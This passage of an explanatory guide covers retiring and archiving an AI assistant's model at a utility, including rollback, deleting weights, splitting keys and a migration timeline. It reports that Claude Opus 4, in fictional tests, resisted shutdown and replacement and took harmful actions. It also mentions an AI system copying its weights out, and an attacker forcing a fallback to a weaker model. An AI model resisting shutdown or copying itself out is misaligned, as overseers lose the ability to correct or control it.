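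If the harness automatically sends questions to the old model whenever the new one fails, an attacker can overload the new model to bring back the weaker one. Returning to the old model should therefore require a decision by the duty engineer. Until then, the old server can stay switched off except for a short weekly start-up on an isolated network to install patches and update its filters.

Returning to the old model can also cause new errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* found that going back to an older model could worsen more individual judgements than the upgrade had. This is expected after a successful upgrade, because going back undoes the new model's improvements. If the utility has changed its prompts since the switch, it should restore the old prompts along with the old weights.

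The option to switch back to the old model should expire on a fixed date, after which administrators delete the old accounts, API keys, firewall rules and network address. They should then confirm that they can't reach the old model from an engineer's computer, from the harness, or with any of the old keys. Microsoft customers can run a similar check, because requests to a retired model on its service return the error "410 Gone".

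### Deleting a model and everything around it

The ETSI standard has provisions on disposal, but the company has to find its own copies. An old model usually leaves more behind than its weights:

| What to find | Where it may be | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Servers, test machines, download folders, container images | Search for the recorded hashes, then for any very large file |
| Adapters | Training machines and laptops | Search for model file formats, and ask whoever trained them |
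| Caches and saved notes | The serving software and the harness | List each program's storage folders and inspect them |
| Backups | Tapes, spare disks, cloud storage | Try to restore the model after the last backup should have expired |
| Logs | Log servers, support tickets, test reports | Search for the old model's name |
| Search indexes | The document store and old copies of it | Check that no index still serves the old assistant |
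| Keys and accounts | Scripts, settings files, password managers | Try each one |

A search by hash won't find a compressed or converted copy, so the company should also search by size. Some items in the table may still be needed, such as the search index for the new assistant or the logs for investigators.

Ordinary deletion often removes only the file's directory entry and leaves the data on the disk. Overwriting can also miss data, because solid-state drives keep spare areas that ordinary programs can't reach. Erasing the weights is easier if the company encrypted them from the beginning, because it can destroy the key and make every copy that depends on it unreadable, including old backups. The company then has to account for every copy of a 32-byte key instead of a 140-gigabyte file, although a key is much easier to copy unnoticed.

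A company can't prove by searching that no other copy of the weights exists, only that it searched properly. Its deletion record should therefore list the places it searched, how it deleted each copy, and any copies it deliberately kept. A second person should repeat some of the searches and sign the record. Customers of a closed model can delete their own logs, training examples and keys, but must take the provider's word about everything on its servers.

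### Reasons to keep the weights

Deletion would make some later investigations impossible. Suppose an engineer is injured in May 2027 and sues the company two years later, claiming that the assistant left out a step. The logs would contain the assistant's answer, but only the original weights would let an expert test whether a planted line had caused it. The expert would also need the serving software, system prompt and document revisions from that day. If the company expects a legal claim, it should ask its lawyers before deleting any of this.

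Researchers need old weights too. Mitra could compare four generations of Gemma only because the earlier ones were still available. A company might also have to restore an old model if its replacement turns out to have a serious flaw, though it would first have to test the old one against the latest attacks.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all publicly released models, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number; storing them costs much less.

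Anthropic lists four drawbacks of retiring models. Some users value a particular model, and researchers still have things to learn from old ones. Models may also act harmfully to avoid being replaced. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued against being shut down and replaced, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that treating retirement more carefully will reduce such behaviour. Finally, and "most speculatively", Anthropic thinks models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

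Anthropic therefore also promises to interview each model before retirement and keep the transcripts, but it does not promise to act on any preferences the model expresses. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give users more support, and Anthropic then did both. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

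Keeping the weights leaves the most options open if models turn out to have interests. It is less clear whether storage itself benefits a model. The essay *Model weight preservation* supports the commitment as a precedent but argues that the case for a direct benefit is weaker and more philosophically difficult than it may first seem. The safety argument is also uncertain, because it rests on behaviour in fictional tests, and Anthropic has not yet offered evidence that promising to keep the weights changes that behaviour.

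### The duty to guard them

Stored weights don't get safer with time, because attacks improve and the model's safeguards don't. Anyone who keeps weights secret therefore has to protect them for as long as they could do harm, even after the people who built the model have left.

Haggstrom argues in *On model weight preservation* that the promise to preserve weights should have an exception. If a company had to shut down a model because it was extremely dangerous, keeping the weights might be reckless, since outsiders could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. This is a good objection to an unconditional promise. The exception could be narrow enough that ordinary retired models would still be preserved, but the company should decide before an emergency who can invoke it.

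A developer with valuable secret weights should keep the archive offline and secure it to at least RAND's level 3, which covers criminal groups and insiders. It should encrypt the files, keep two copies in different buildings, and store the key separately. It can also split the key so that no single employee can open the archive.

One way to split a key uses a parabola. The key is a number, and software draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at that number. Each of five people receives one point on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola and therefore the key, but two points fit a parabola through every possible number, so two people learn nothing. (Real systems do this with whole numbers and remainders, so that the shares are exact.)

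The number of people required is a compromise between theft and loss. Suppose that over ten years, each share has a 20 percent chance of being lost and a 5 percent chance of being stolen, independently of the others:

| Shares needed | Chance that the owner can't open the archive | Chance that a thief gets enough shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
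| 5 of 5 | 67.2% | less than 0.0001% |

Requiring all five shares would almost rule out theft but would probably lock the owner out. Checking each year who still has a share would greatly reduce the risk of loss, because the holders could issue new shares while enough old ones remained.

The archive also needs a rule for reopening it. A reasonable rule would require a written purpose, approval from two managers outside the team that wants the model, and an end date. Staff would load the weights on an isolated machine, keep a log, and delete the working copy afterwards. Anyone who wanted to put the model back into service would have to get it approved as a new system, with new tests, however well it did when last in use.

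### Why nobody can recall open weights

The developer of an open-weight model can't decide for everyone else whether to keep or delete the old weights. It can remove the download, change the licence for future versions and ask other sites to delete their copies. But people will already have the files on their own disks, and some will have made compressed or further-trained versions under new names. The developer often doesn't know who these people are, and they can run the model without connecting to the developer's servers. A court could order a known company to delete its copy, but it couldn't enforce such an order against someone it can't identify.

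Removal can still reduce the number of new users, especially casual ones. The developer should leave a notice at the old address with the model's hashes, the reason for the withdrawal and a suggested replacement. It should also keep the account so nobody else can register the name.

Developers can't undo a release, so they have to weigh the risks beforehand. The permanence of a release also makes storage simpler for the utility, which only has to keep its copy unaltered and protect the private logs and documents that go with it.

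### The utility's plan

Suppose the managers accept the estimate of 2 million for an incident and decide to replace the model in 2027. Their plan might look like this:

| Date | Step | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Finish the list of everything that uses the old model | Each use has an owner |
| 1 February | Move the old model to serving software with support until at least the end of 2027, and start testing candidates | The 50 stored answers still match |
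| 26 March | Choose a replacement | At least 388 of 400 stored questions right, no missing lockout step, and at most 3 successes in 300 new attacks |
| 5 April to 14 May | Run both models on real questions | An engineer has reviewed every important difference |
| 17 to 28 May | Have an outside tester attack the new system, instead of waiting for the yearly test in June | The team has fixed or restricted anything serious |
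| 1 June | Switch one team of engineers | One week without a serious error |
| 8 June | Switch everyone else and turn off the old server | The duty engineer has practised the way back |
| 8 July | End the way back and revoke all access | Every attempt to reach the old model fails |
| 6 October | Confirm that the last ordinary backups have expired after 90 days | An attempted restore finds nothing |
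| June 2028, then every year | Check the archive's hashes and key holders, and load the model on an isolated machine | The stored answers still match |
| June 2032 | Decide whether to delete the archive | The lawyers know of no open claim |

If no supported serving software can run the old weights, the February step will fail. The company should then restrict the assistant to finding documents and bring the other dates forward where it can, without skipping the tests.

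The archive will hold the weights, tokenizer, chat template, settings, serving software, test results, and the logs and document revisions that the lawyers want to keep. The utility will encrypt the archive, store one copy at each of two sites, and divide the key among three people, any two of whom can open the archive. It will delete every other copy of the old weights, mainly so that nobody rebuilds a server from one by mistake. The new model will get its own inventory record on the day of the switch, and this time the entry for its weights will include a review date.
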